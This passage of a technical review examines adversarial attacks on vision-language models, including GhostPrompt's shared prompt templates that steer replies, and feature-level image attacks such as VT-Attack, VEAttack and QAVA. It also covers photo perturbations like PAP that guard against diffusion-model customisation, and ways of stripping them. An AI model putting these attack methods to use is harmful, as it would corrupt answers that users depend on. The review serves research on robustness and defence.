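The same min-max idea applies when an attacker controls the text but doesn't know the image. *GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers websites where people share prompt templates. An attacker publishes a template with a few extra words at the end. When users copy it and add their own pictures, the model gives the reply the attacker chose.

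If t is the added text and v is a change to the image, the objective is

min over t of the average over images x of [ max over v of L(x + v, t) ]

The roles are the reverse of CroPA's. The image perturbation makes the chosen reply less likely, and the attacker discards the perturbation at the end. The text must consist of real tokens, so Zeng and colleagues first let each position hold a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary. They adjust the weights by gradient descent, then keep the token with the largest weight at each position. Further loss terms make the text read more naturally and resemble harmless instructions.

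On MS-COCO photographs, the text made MiniGPT-4 reply "Yes" at a rate of 0.64, BLIP-2 at 0.60 and InstructBLIP at 0.55. Multi-I, the counterpart of Multi-P that optimises the text over several ordinary images, reached 0.36, 0.31 and 0.28. Some of the "Yes" replies might have occurred without the text, since some questions have that answer anyway, but the rates for "too late" were nearly as high.

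Multi-I searches for tokens differently from GhostPrompt, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the worst-case images. GhostPrompt still reached 0.56 on MiniGPT-4 without the two language-related terms, but its remaining lead over Multi-I could come from the token search. A more direct test optimised the text over 1,000 ordinary images. Success rose quickly, then levelled off at a fairly low rate, while GhostPrompt, which uses 20 images by default, improved more slowly but ended much higher. As with CroPA, making the examples harder kept helping after adding more had stopped.

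Zeng and colleagues describe the image step as a regulariser that stops the text from fitting particular images. They don't claim that the altered images resemble the ones users will upload, and the method doesn't seem to depend on that resemblance. This lends some support to reading CroPA the same way, although their evidence doesn't measure sensitivity directly either.

GhostPrompt is weaker than the best image attacks, probably because a short string of tokens gives the attacker far fewer choices than 150,528 colour values. On LLaVA it reached only 0.36 for "Yes", three points above the best rival method. The attacker also optimises the added text for one particular template, so the text has to work with unknown images but not with unknown questions.

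## Can the distribution of prompts be modelled instead of listed?

CroPA still starts from a written list and explores only a small neighbourhood around each prompt. An alternative is to estimate the distribution of prompts and draw fresh samples from it at every step. Wan, Song and colleagues (2024) do this for text-to-image models in *Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Customized Diffusion Models*. Their method, PAP, perturbs photographs to protect them from people who want to generate fakes.

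### Protecting photos from customisation

A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise added to a picture, given the noisy picture and a prompt. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt. DreamBooth, the leading customisation method, fine-tunes the model on a few photos of one person and links that person to a made-up word such as "sks". Anyone with the customised model can then ask for "a cyberpunk style photo of sks person".

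The training loss for a photo x and a prompt embedding c is

L(x, c) = average of ‖z − ẑ(xₜ, t, c)‖² over the noise z and the step t

where xₜ is the photo after t steps of added noise and ẑ is the model's prediction of that noise. The photo's owner chooses a perturbation that raises this loss, so that a stranger who fine-tunes on the altered photos gets a model that draws the person badly. Unlike in the attacks on VLMs, the altered photo is training material and is no longer present when the stranger types a prompt. It can affect the result only through the weights of the customised model.

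Earlier protections such as AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth raise the loss for one fixed prompt. *PID* (2024) found that these protections can become less effective if someone fine-tunes with a different prompt.

### From a reference prompt to a Gaussian

PAP's objective is the expected loss over a modelled distribution Q̂:

choose δ to maximise E[ L(x + δ, c) ] for c drawn from Q̂, with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

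The printed version has the reference prompt inside the loss instead of the sampled one, which would make the expectation pointless, but the pseudocode uses the sample. The method has four steps:

1. Write a reference prompt that roughly describes the photo, such as "a photo of sks person", and call its embedding c₀.
2. Adjust the embedding by gradient descent to lower the loss on the clean photo. The result, c*, stands for the most probable prompt.
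3. Fit a Gaussian, or bell curve, around c*.
4. Draw an embedding from the Gaussian, move every pixel value one signed step that raises the loss for it, project back into the budget, and repeat.

The third step uses the Laplace approximation, a standard way to replace a complicated distribution with a Gaussian. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of c given the photo and the reference prompt is proportional to

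g(c) = p(x, c₀ | c) · p(c)

At the peak c*, the slope of log g is zero, so the first term that matters nearby is the curvature:

log g(c) ≈ log g(c*) − ½ (c − c*)ᵀ H (c − c*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of −log g at the peak, and it measures how steeply the probability falls in each direction. Taking the exponential of both sides gives a Gaussian with mean c* and covariance H⁻¹. A sharp peak has a large H, so its Gaussian approximation is narrow.

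Suppose the embedding is a single positive number and log g(c) = 4 ln c − 2c. The slope, 4/c − 2, is zero at c = 2. The second derivative there is −4/2² = −1, so H = 1 and the Gaussian has mean 2 and variance 1. At c = 3, the true density is 0.69 of its peak and the Gaussian gives 0.61, which is close. At c = 5, the true density is 0.097 of its peak and the Gaussian gives 0.011, which is too low by a factor of almost nine.

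### What the approximation leaves out

The factor p(c) describes how likely a prompt is before the photo is considered, so information about users' habits would enter there. Wan and colleagues drop it and look for the peak by minimising the diffusion loss alone, which finds the embedding that best fits the photo under the model. Q̂ is therefore closer to a distribution of captions for the photo than to a distribution of requests, since a stranger who customises a model usually wants pictures that differ from the photo.

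The Hessian is also too large to compute. The embedding of a prompt has 59,136 numbers, so H has about 3.5 billion entries, and inverting it would be harder still. Wan and colleagues replace H⁻¹ with one variance v for every direction:

v = ‖c₀ − c*‖² / ( 2 · [ L(x, c₀) − L(x, c*) ] )

If the search moves the embedding a distance of 0.4 and lowers the loss from 0.30 to 0.28, then v = 0.16/0.04 = 4. In one dimension, this formula is exact for a quadratic loss. In 59,136 dimensions, it measures the curvature along the line from c₀ to c* and applies it in every direction. If the true variance were 0.25 along that line and 100 in another direction, PAP would use 0.25 for both, so its samples would have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the second direction instead of 10.

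Wan and colleagues argue that this loses little accuracy, because the cosine dissimilarity between their estimate and the true H⁻¹ is at most 0.0909, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. But cosine dissimilarity ignores size. Multiplying v by a hundred would not change the dissimilarity, so the bound can't show that the spread is right.

The bound also nearly assumes its conclusion. It ignores any interaction between directions, takes 0.05 as the smallest variance in any direction, and assumes that the square root of the sum of the squared variances is below 12.5. With 51,396 directions, the number used in that part of the derivation, variances of exactly 0.05 would already give 11.3, which leaves little room for the variances to differ.

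The pseudocode recalculates the variance v at every image step, using one random noise sample and one random time step. If c* has a higher loss than c₀ on that draw, v is negative, which is impossible for a variance, and the pseudocode doesn't handle this case.

### Results on ten prompts

Wan and colleagues tested PAP on 600 face photos from CelebA-HQ and 600 from VGGFace2, with 12 photos per person. They also used 100 WikiArt paintings, 20 per artist, to test whether the method prevents style imitation. They customised Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DreamBooth and generated pictures from ten prompts, one identical to the reference prompt and nine unseen. The perturbation budget was 0.05, or about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

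The table gives CLIP-I averaged over the ten prompts. CLIP-I measures how similar the generated pictures are to the originals, so lower values mean stronger protection.

| Protection | CelebA-HQ | VGGFace2 | WikiArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.784 | 0.657 | 0.772 |
| AdvDM | 0.673 | 0.593 | 0.650 |
| IAdvDM | 0.696 | 0.580 | 0.655 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.637 | 0.548 | 0.646 |
| PAP | 0.554 | 0.516 | 0.564 |

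PAP does best on all three datasets, and on the other five measures too. On the training prompt alone, it's about level with Anti-DreamBooth. The similarity between the generated faces and the real person, measured by a face-recognition model, was 0.33 with PAP, 0.34 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.55 without protection. PAP's advantage therefore seems to come from the unseen prompts, as intended.

The paper's own results show that prompt-specific perturbations have some effect on unseen prompts, although it calls them "inevitably futile" there. Nine of the ten prompts were new to Anti-DreamBooth as well, yet it lowered the similarity on CelebA-HQ from 0.784 to 0.637. Its effect does weaken on unseen prompts. It raised BRISQUE, a score for poor image quality, from 21.2 to 40.1 on the training prompt, but only from 26.7 to 31.7 on "a headshot photo of sks person".

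A more serious gap is that every rival method was optimised on a single prompt. PAP beats these methods, but the experiments don't compare it with an attack optimised on an average over ten or fifty prompts, which is the method PAP is meant to replace. In Luo and colleagues' experiments on VLMs, ten prompts gave nearly all the benefit of a longer list. If the same happened here, a short list might match PAP without any model of the distribution.

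### Does the Gaussian cover real requests?

A Gaussian has one peak, but real requests may form several clusters. One stranger might want a realistic portrait, another a cartoon, and a third a picture of the person at a political rally. In an invented one-dimensional example, 60% of requests lie around 0 and 40% around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace approximation at the higher peak gives a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Only about one in a trillion samples from it lands above 7, so the optimisation would practically never include requests from the second cluster. This is the same problem of unseen query types, and drawing more samples from the same Gaussian wouldn't solve it. Wan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the error can be large for a distribution with several peaks.

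The test prompts for faces hardly probe this weakness, since all ten describe a picture of "sks person" in some style or format. The WikiArt prompts are more varied and include a dog, a modern building and the Mona Lisa "in the style of sks painting". PAP still clearly outperformed the other methods on these, which suggests that its protection can extend to prompts that differ somewhat from the reference prompt.

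The method is meant for unknown prompts, but it still depends on the owner supplying a good reference prompt. With an empty one, CLIP-I was 0.72 on CelebA-HQ, 0.61 on VGGFace2 and 0.69 on WikiArt, worse than all three competing methods in the table. Wan and colleagues explain that the reference helps the short search reach a good estimate and is also needed to set the spread of the distribution.

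Wan and colleagues offer as evidence of coverage a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings, in which the test prompts lie inside the modelled distribution. However, prompts that fall inside it in two dimensions can be far outside it in the other 59,134. Samples are also unlikely to land near any real prompt, because in 59,136 dimensions a sample typically lies about 243 standard deviations from the centre in a random direction, but only about one standard deviation along the line towards any particular rewording. Wan and colleagues concede that many samples correspond to no meaningful text, and suggest rejecting those in future work.

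PAP may therefore work for the same reason that CroPA's shifted embeddings seem to, by favouring perturbations that don't depend on the exact prompt. Random noise could do that without resembling what people type. Consistent with this, Wan and colleagues found that PAP worked almost as well when they replaced the estimated variance, apparently that of the prompt embedding, with some fixed values. On VGGFace2, similarity to the real face (lower is better) was 0.34 with the estimate and only slightly higher, 0.38, with a variance of either 1 or 5. It rose to 0.44 with a variance of 20.

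Another test varied the number of steps in the search for c*. On WikiArt, CLIP-I fell from 0.646 with no steps to 0.587 with ten and 0.564 with fifteen. The zero-step result is identical to Anti-DreamBooth's, because without a search there is neither a new centre nor a spread. The test therefore can't separate the benefit of moving the prompt from the benefit of sampling around it. Sampling around the original reference prompt would separate them, because it would add the spread without moving the centre. For the same protection task, *Make the Most of Everything* (2025) first makes an adversarial attack on the prompt embedding, then uses the result to guide the image perturbation.

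### An independent comparison

*Privacy Protection Against Personalized Text-to-Image Synthesis via Cross-image Consistency Constraints* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares PAP with its own method, CAP, on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The tests used about 50 people from each face dataset, a budget of 0.05, a seen prompt ("a photo of sks person") and an unseen one ("a dslr portrait of sks person"). The table gives the similarity between generated and real faces, counted as zero if the software found no face. Lower is again better for the owner.

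| Protection | CelebA-HQ, seen | CelebA-HQ, unseen | VGGFace2, seen | VGGFace2, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.425 | 0.320 | 0.178 | 0.144 |
| PAP | 0.380 | 0.320 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| SimAC | 0.108 | 0.037 | 0.145 | 0.049 |
| CAP | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.081 | 0.018 |

On CelebA-HQ, PAP's advantage over Anti-DreamBooth disappears on the unseen prompt, even though that prompt closely rewords the reference and a local Gaussian should handle such cases best. On VGGFace2, PAP roughly halves the similarity on both prompts. SimAC beats PAP on the unseen prompt in both datasets without modelling prompts. It improves on Anti-DreamBooth by accounting for how different denoising steps and internal features affect the picture. CAP gives a person's altered photos a shared visual style, so that the customised model learns the disturbance as part of the person.

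These results suggest that the part of the diffusion process the owner disturbs can matter more than how they represent the prompts. But one unseen prompt is a limited test, and Wang and colleagues had an interest in CAP's success. Their table has no figures for unprotected photos, so it's unclear how much of the 0.320, if any, is due to protection.

*Location Matters* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shares PAP's threat model, in which the owner knows neither the stranger's model nor the prompts, but optimises the perturbation on the image encoder alone. The paper reports a face similarity of at most 0.15 under its two main test prompts, again on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but does not include PAP in the comparison.

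Neither PAP's original tests nor the comparison with CAP used a diffusion model newer than Stable Diffusion 2.1. This is common in the field, and *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) still uses version 1.5 to make and test its perturbations. Success on these models is weak evidence about what a stranger could do with a current one.

### Removing the perturbation first

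A stranger can also try to clean the photos before fine-tuning. Wan and colleagues tested this on the WikiArt paintings with DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. DiffPure raised PAP's CLIP-I from 0.56 to 0.64, still below the 0.77 for unprotected paintings and the 0.69 for Anti-DreamBooth after the same treatment. PAP kept a little over 60% of its effect as measured by CLIP-I and about 30% as measured by BRISQUE.

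Both figures may overstate PAP's protection, because the unprotected paintings didn't go through DiffPure. Purification alters a picture's details even when there is nothing to remove, so it could have caused some of the remaining difference. The tests with JPEG compression and blurring have a similar flaw, because they measure only the quality of the generated pictures, which the compression or blurring could itself reduce. They don't measure whether the model still copies the artist's style.

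Tests of related protections are discouraging. *Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied simple smoothing filters and diffusion-based purification to photos protected by four methods, including Anti-DreamBooth and SimAC, and none of the methods kept its protective effect. The paper didn't test PAP, but PAP uses the same kind of signed gradient steps on the same loss as Anti-DreamBooth, so there is little reason to expect it to be much more robust. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (Sun, 2026) found that pixel-level protections of portraits hold up poorly under sequences of common image transformations.

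Newer image models make protective perturbations easier to remove. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to general-purpose models such as FLUX and GPT-4o with prompts as simple as "Denoise the image". This defeated six protection schemes, which did not include PAP, and larger and more advanced models removed the perturbations better. Pleimling and colleagues point out that the owner has only one chance to protect a picture, while anyone who has saved a copy can wait for a better model.

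One response is to optimise the perturbation to survive purification. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that its method, AntiPure, remains effective after diffusion-based cleaning. But it assumes white-box access, so the owner would need to know in advance what the stranger will use.

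## Can the user's text be left out of the optimisation?

Shadow prompts, CroPA's shifted embeddings and PAP's Gaussian all stand in for text the attacker hasn't seen. With many VLMs, the attacker doesn't need a stand-in, because the loss can be computed on activations that don't depend on the text. LLaVA's visual tokens are W · g(x), where x is the image, g the vision encoder and W a projection matrix, so the language model receives the same damaged tokens whatever the user asks.

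A feature-level loss measures this damage directly. The attacker runs the encoder on the clean image and the altered image, and looks for the perturbation that makes the two sets of features as different as possible:

maximise D( g(x + δ), g(x) ), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here D is some measure of difference. The query q doesn't appear in the formula, so the attacker doesn't need to estimate a distribution or write a list.

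### What every query shares

In principle, matching visual tokens exactly would guarantee that an attack works for every prompt, which optimising over a finite list of prompts cannot do. A photograph can influence LLaVA's answer only through its visual tokens. If an attacker could make the photograph of the red bus produce exactly the same tokens as a photograph of a cat, the model would respond to every prompt as if it had received the cat photograph.

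A small perturbation budget rarely allows an exact match, and the loss above only pushes the features away from their original values. This doesn't guarantee that any particular answer changes. The model might answer "Is it daytime?" the same way with the damaged features as with the clean ones.

In an invented example, an image's features are three numbers. The answer about the bus's colour depends on the first, the answer about how many people there are depends on the second, and no answer depends on the third. An answer changes if the number it depends on moves by at least 2.

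| Change to the three features | Squared distance | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 25 | Colour |
| (3, 3, 3) | 27 | Colour and people |
| (0, 0, 9) | 81 | None |

An end-to-end attack on the colour question could produce the change in the top row, because nothing in its loss rewards damage to the second number. A feature-level attack might produce the middle row, which affects both answers. But if D is squared distance, the bottom row scores highest, although it is useless to the attacker. Leaving out the text removes the problem of unseen prompts, but a large change in the features may not affect the language model's output.

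### VT-Attack

*Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) combines three losses in a method called VT-Attack. The vision encoder cuts an image into small square patches and outputs a feature vector for each, plus a class token that summarises the whole image.

The feature loss pushes each patch's vector away from its value in the clean image. Wang and colleagues compute the difference using squared error or KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

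The attacker uses K-means clustering to sort the clean image's patch vectors into groups, which often correspond to an object or region. The relation loss pushes each vector away from the centre of its original group. Without this term, the vector for a patch of dog fur could move far from its starting point and still lie close to the vectors for other patches of fur.

The semantics loss uses CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The loss makes the altered image's class token less similar to the vector for a correct caption. This caption describes the picture, so the attacker can write it without knowing the user's query.

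VT-Attack adds the three losses with equal weight and takes 1,000 signed gradient steps within a budget of 8/255. It is often called a grey-box attack because the attacker needs access only to the encoder.

Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs on eight VLMs, asking each model for a one-sentence description. They scored each description by its CLIP similarity to the clean photograph, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The end-to-end attack in the table computes its loss on the model's output.

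| Model | Clean image | End-to-end attack | VT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 31.94 | 24.87 | 20.33 |
| Otter | 30.87 | 26.52 | 16.76 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 31.49 | 22.14 | 18.18 |
| OpenFlamingo | 31.95 | 24.38 | 17.48 |
| BLIP-2 | 30.44 | 24.33 | 20.32 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.45 | 26.53 | 20.64 |
| InstructBLIP | 31.07 | 24.61 | 20.47 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 32.61 | 21.12 | 17.11 |

The mPLUG-Owl2 figure omits the semantics loss because the model's encoder has no matching text encoder. VT-Attack performs best on all eight models, but combining the losses contributes little. On LLaVA, the feature loss alone reached 20.83 and the relation loss alone 20.58. Adding the semantics loss to the other two made the attack slightly weaker on OpenFlamingo and InstructBLIP.

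In one LLaVA example, the clean photograph showed a dog lying on the ground. After the end-to-end attack, the model described a small puppy sitting on a fence, and after VT-Attack it described a person holding a mobile phone. The end-to-end attack made the description wrong but left the dog recognisable, so the model might still have answered a question about the animal correctly.

A test on Otter is more directly relevant to unseen prompts. Wang and colleagues used ten prompts for each of three tasks and judged by hand whether the answers were false. They also added harmless random noise to the images to measure how often the model makes mistakes without an attack.

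| Attack | Captions | General questions | Detailed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.089 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| End-to-end | 0.812 | 0.137 | 0.174 |
| Semantics loss only | 0.860 | 0.315 | 0.657 |
| Feature loss only | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.784 |
| VT-Attack | 0.914 | 0.715 | 0.828 |

The end-to-end attack does well on captions but hardly better than random noise on questions. The test's "detailed questions" include requests for a detailed description, so the attack seems to fail even on a prompt that closely resembles captioning. VT-Attack is somewhat weaker on general questions but still about five times as successful as the end-to-end attack.

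General questions include "Is there a pen in the image?", which a model can often answer correctly by guessing. Some of VT-Attack's failures may therefore come from lucky guesses by a model that can no longer recognise what is in the image.

### VEAttack

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, simplify the method to a single loss, the cosine similarity between the clean and altered patch features:

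minimise cos( g(x + δ), g(x) ), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Mei and colleagues chose it because a loss based on distance can concentrate the change in a few feature dimensions that the connector hardly uses, like the (0, 0, 9) row in the invented example. At a budget of 4/255 on LLaVA-1.5, minimising cosine similarity lowered the CIDEr score for captions from 115.5 to 7.1, while maximising Euclidean distance lowered it only to 39.6.

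They describe cosine similarity as the best choice on every benchmark, but in their figures for VQAv2 questions at the same budget, KL divergence lowered accuracy to 33.2%, compared with 38.4% for cosine similarity. So the best way to damage features can depend on the task even when the loss contains no text.

The attack's strength also depends on which part of the encoder's output it targets. LLaVA's language model receives the patch features but not the class token, though a classifier might rely on that token. Attacking only the class token left the caption score at 25.5. Attacking both left it at 10.5, which was a weaker attack than using the patches alone.

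#### Does the damage reach the language model?

Mei and colleagues prove that, with a linear connector W, damage to the patch features can't disappear before it reaches the language model. If ΔF is the change in the features and ΔH is the resulting change in the visual tokens, then

‖ΔH‖ ≥ σ · ‖ΔF‖

where σ is the smallest singular value of W, the least by which W can stretch any vector. They report a value of about 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A feature change of size 10 would then alter the visual tokens by at least 5.97. The bound is possible because W maps each patch from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, so it doesn't have to discard anything.

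The proof doesn't establish its bound for the whole of LLaVA-1.5's connector, which is a small neural network with a nonlinear step between two matrices. A singular value of one matrix isn't enough to give that bound. The proof also doesn't cover what the language model does with the altered tokens. The connector problem is worse with a Q-Former. The one in InstructBLIP takes in 257 vectors of 1,408 numbers and outputs 32 vectors of 768, about a fifteenth as many numbers, so some changes to the features must leave its output unchanged.

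Experimental evidence suggests that attacking the encoder is good enough for LLaVA. When Mei and colleagues added a loss on all the language model's hidden states, the score fell slightly further on Flickr30k captions, from 6.3 to 5.4, but rose from 7.1 to 7.3 on COCO captions. The run took almost four times as long.

#### Captions suffer more than questions

At a budget of 4/255, VEAttack lowered COCO caption scores by 94.5% on average across OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy fell by 75.7% on TextVQA, but by only 45.2% on VQAv2. The paper's abstract misleadingly gives 75.7% as its result for question answering.

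Neither VT-Attack nor VEAttack is clearly better for visual question answering. On VQAv2, VT-Attack reduced performance more, by 59.9%, but it took ten times as many steps. At the tighter budget of 2/255, VEAttack reduced performance by 40.3%, compared with 25.8% for VT-Attack.

Mei and colleagues suggest that questions are harder to disrupt than captions because the language model relies more on the text when answering them. In LLaVA's attention layers, the average attention from the answer to the user's instruction was 0.47 for questions and 0.35 for captions, while attention to the image was 0.08 and 0.10. Attention scores are only a rough guide to what a model uses. Guessing may be a simpler explanation for much of the difference in how hard they are to disrupt, since a model without any picture can still get "yes" or "white" right by chance but has almost no chance of producing the right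 caption.

#### Compared with an end-to-end attack

The most useful comparison in the VEAttack paper is between VEAttack and APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. APGD has access to all of LLaVA-1.5-7B and uses an end-to-end loss for one task at a time. The budget is 4/255, and lower scores again mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | COCO captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
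|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| APGD, optimised on COCO captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| APGD, optimised on VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| APGD, optimised on OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| VEAttack | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

On both sets of questions, APGD does more damage than VEAttack when it is optimised for the task being tested, and less when it isn't. On VQAv2, VEAttack does about three-quarters as much damage as the matched APGD attack. An attacker who expects a particular question would still do better with an end-to-end loss, and one who doesn't know what to expect would do better with VEAttack.

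Images that APGD optimised on captions did more damage on OK-VQA than images optimised on VQAv2, even though both datasets consist of questions. A caption mentions several parts of a picture, so a loss on the whole caption may spread the damage more widely than a loss on a one-word answer. If so, a short list of shadow prompts that ask for long descriptions might cover more than a longer list of narrow questions. The OK-VQA result is from one model, and it fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' test on Otter, where the end-to-end attack succeeded on captions but not on questions.

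A stronger end-to-end method, which combines several attacks, reduced accuracy on TextVQA to zero, compared with 10.1% for VEAttack. The combined method took 41.9 hours on the COCO captions, while VEAttack took 8.5, about a fifth of the time. Mei and colleagues claim an eightfold saving, but that figure comes from a version of VEAttack with half the steps and twice the budget.

Each end-to-end attack in these comparisons targets a single task. The results show that narrow optimisation transfers poorly, but the comparisons with VEAttack and VT-Attack do not include an attack that averages over a varied list of prompts.

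### When the connector reads the question

QAVA, which Zhang and colleagues developed for models with a Q-Former, allows a comparison with lists of prompts. InstructBLIP's Q-Former takes the prompt as input, so they place the loss on the Q-Former's output, before the language model generates an answer.

If Z(x, q) is the Q-Former's output for image x and question q, the attacker maximises the mean squared difference

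(1 / (32 · 768)) · ‖ Z(x + δ, q) − Z(x, q) ‖²

averaged over the shadow prompts. QAVA therefore still needs some text, but it doesn't need an answer to push away from, and it never runs the language model. With ten questions it took 387 seconds and 6.3 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the end-to-end attack needed 32.6 gigabytes.

The table gives VQA scores for the Vicuna-7B version of InstructBLIP, which scored 78.00 on clean images. The C&W optimisation method penalises large pixel changes instead of capping them.

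| Questions used with the Q-Former loss | Projected gradient descent | C&W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 random | 45.70 (±1.06) | 43.16 (±1.03) |
| 5 random | 43.59 (±1.16) | 42.18 (±1.15) |
| 10 random | 44.85 (±1.07) | 41.85 (±0.83) |
| 25 random | 44.07 (±0.83) | 40.98 (±1.71) |
| The 50 true questions | 44.41 | 41.82 |

With projected gradient descent, one random question comes within 1.3 points of the true questions, and 25 random questions do slightly better than the true ones. With the end-to-end loss, 25 random questions and the true questions are 12 points apart (54.53 against 42.41).

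Moving the loss to the Q-Former gives an end-to-end attacker most of the benefit of knowing what users will ask. With 25 random questions, such an attacker could lower the score by 12.1 points by learning the true questions, or by 10.5 points by moving the loss and still using 25 random questions.

The Q-Former loss's effect depends much less on which questions the attacker chose, but the loss isn't stronger in general. With the true questions, it did slightly worse than the end-to-end loss (44.41 against 42.41).

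#### How much text is enough?

On the FlanT5-XL version of InstructBLIP, the scores still levelled off early, but the attacker needed about five questions rather than one. The score was 41.54 with one random question, 36.30 with five and 36.11 with the true questions. With C&W, the corresponding scores were 20.47, 11.99 and 9.61.

The source of the questions made little difference on this version either. Random questions gave scores of 34.3 to 34.5 whether or not Zhang and colleagues balanced the question types, and questions written for the image gave 35.8. With C&W, all of these lists gave scores between 9.0 and 10.6.

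"One random question" may not mean a single fixed question. The pseudocode draws new questions at every step, so an attack of 20 steps with one question per step could use 20 different questions. In the description of the method, however, the attacker chooses the questions once, at the start. Zhang and colleagues also present drawing new batches at each step as a later improvement, which would be redundant if the original already did so. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they would show that a small batch per step is enough, but not that a single question is enough for the whole attack.

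#### Requests unlike the ones on the list

The attack also works on captions. Optimising on ten random questions lowered InstructBLIP's caption score from 160.5 to 16.9 with the Q-Former loss and to 71.4 with the end-to-end loss. On OpenFlamingo, Multi-P and CroPA were weakest on captions, so this is a large improvement in coverage, although the model and the measure are different.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 8,000 image-question pairs from VizWiz, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people. These questions are closer to real user queries than most prompts in this literature. The score on clean images was 33.08. An end-to-end attack that knew the exact question for each image lowered it to 10.48, and the Q-Former loss with ten random questions from VQA v2 lowered it to 10.69. The low clean score limits how much the two attacks could differ, but these results show no sign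 that the attacker needed to know the questions.

Yes/no questions are harder to attack than open-ended ones. On VQA v2, optimising the attack on 25 random questions lowered the yes/no score from 94.29 to 73.32, and optimising it on the true questions lowered it to 73.75. The open-ended score fell from 66.98 to 20.15 and 21.12 respectively. Since knowing the yes/no questions in advance doesn't help, the model probably still answers many of them correctly by guessing or using general knowledge, not because the random questions failed to cover the true ones.

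#### The exceptions among BLIP-2 models

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two losses on other versions of both models, using 25 random questions for the end-to-end loss and ten for the Q-Former loss. The Q-Former loss did better by 10 to 15 points on all four versions of InstructBLIP, but the results for BLIP-2 were mixed.

| BLIP-2 version | Clean image | End-to-end loss | Q-Former loss |
|---|---|---|---|
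| OPT-2.7B | 45.64 | 34.56 | 19.15 |
| OPT-6.7B | 48.26 | 15.25 | 19.49 |
| FlanT5-XL | 62.05 | 29.39 | 32.28 |
| FlanT5-XXL | 62.10 | 29.11 | 26.93 |

The end-to-end loss did better by about 4 points on OPT-6.7B and 3 points on FlanT5-XL. Its longer list of questions may have helped, but a longer list wouldn't affect the Q-Former loss if these are the standard versions of BLIP-2, whose Q-Former doesn't read the prompt.

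On such a model, an end-to-end attack also has to work through visual tokens that every question shares, so some of its damage carries over to other questions. It also steers the change towards features that the language model uses. This could explain why the two losses are closer on BLIP-2 than on InstructBLIP, but it doesn't explain the 15-point lead of the Q-Former loss on OPT-2.7B.

### Why do irrelevant questions work?

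Zhang and colleagues don't explain this. The question may matter little because most of the damage happens earlier, in the encoder. The Q-Former gets all its visual information from the encoder's features, which don't depend on the prompt. A perturbation that badly disturbs the Q-Former's output for "What colour is the bus?" may do so by spoiling those features in general, which would also spoil the output for any other question.

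An end-to-end loss gives the attacker an easier way to succeed. To change "red" to "blue", the attack only needs to switch the language model's choice between two words, and it can do this with a change that affects little else. The Q-Former loss instead rewards a large change across all 24,576 output numbers, which is less likely to be specific to one question.

Wang and colleagues' results lend this some support, since VT-Attack spoiled InstructBLIP's descriptions through the encoder alone, but they tested that model only on descriptions. A direct test would measure how far QAVA's perturbations move the encoder's features, and compare QAVA with a pure encoder attack on the same 1,600 image-question pairs. If the encoder attack did equally well, the attacker wouldn't need questions even for a model whose connector reads them.

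### Wrong answers, but not a chosen sentence

Leaving out the user's text means giving up control over the reply. VT-Attack, VEAttack and QAVA all push features away from their original values without specifying where they should end up. The model then describes something the attacker didn't choose, such as a person with a mobile phone instead of a dog. None of these losses includes a target sentence like "Sorry, I can't provide that information", so there is no reason to expect the model to produce it.

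An attacker can regain some control by pulling the features towards those of a chosen picture. Mittal and colleagues did this with generated pictures of the target, but combined it with CroPA's end-to-end loss to get the exact words. A picture of a bomb can be used to make a model report a bomb, but no picture corresponds in the same way to a refusal or to "unknown".

Damaging the visual tokens should also have little effect on queries that don't need the picture. If someone attaches the image and asks for the capital of Portugal, the model should still be able to answer correctly. By contrast, ImageProtector, whose end-to-end loss includes the refusal itself, made models refuse 84% of general-knowledge questions.

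Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*. They argue that perturbing the visual features changes the model's perception of the image but not its interpretation of the task, which is determined only when image and text interact inside the language model. An attacker who wants the model to carry out a different task would then have to optimise at that stage, where the user's text also affects the result.

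The examples from VT-Attack fit this argument. The attacked model still writes a short caption as the user asked, but the caption describes something that isn't in the picture, which is enough for an attacker who wants wrong answers. There is weaker evidence about where in the language model the task is determined. When Yang and colleagues optimised against early, middle or final layers, success on other models differed by only about half a point to three points. Their attacker also knows the user's prompt, so their results don't show that attacking these layers would work for prompts the attacker doesn't know.

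## How does the attacker's goal change the coverage problem?

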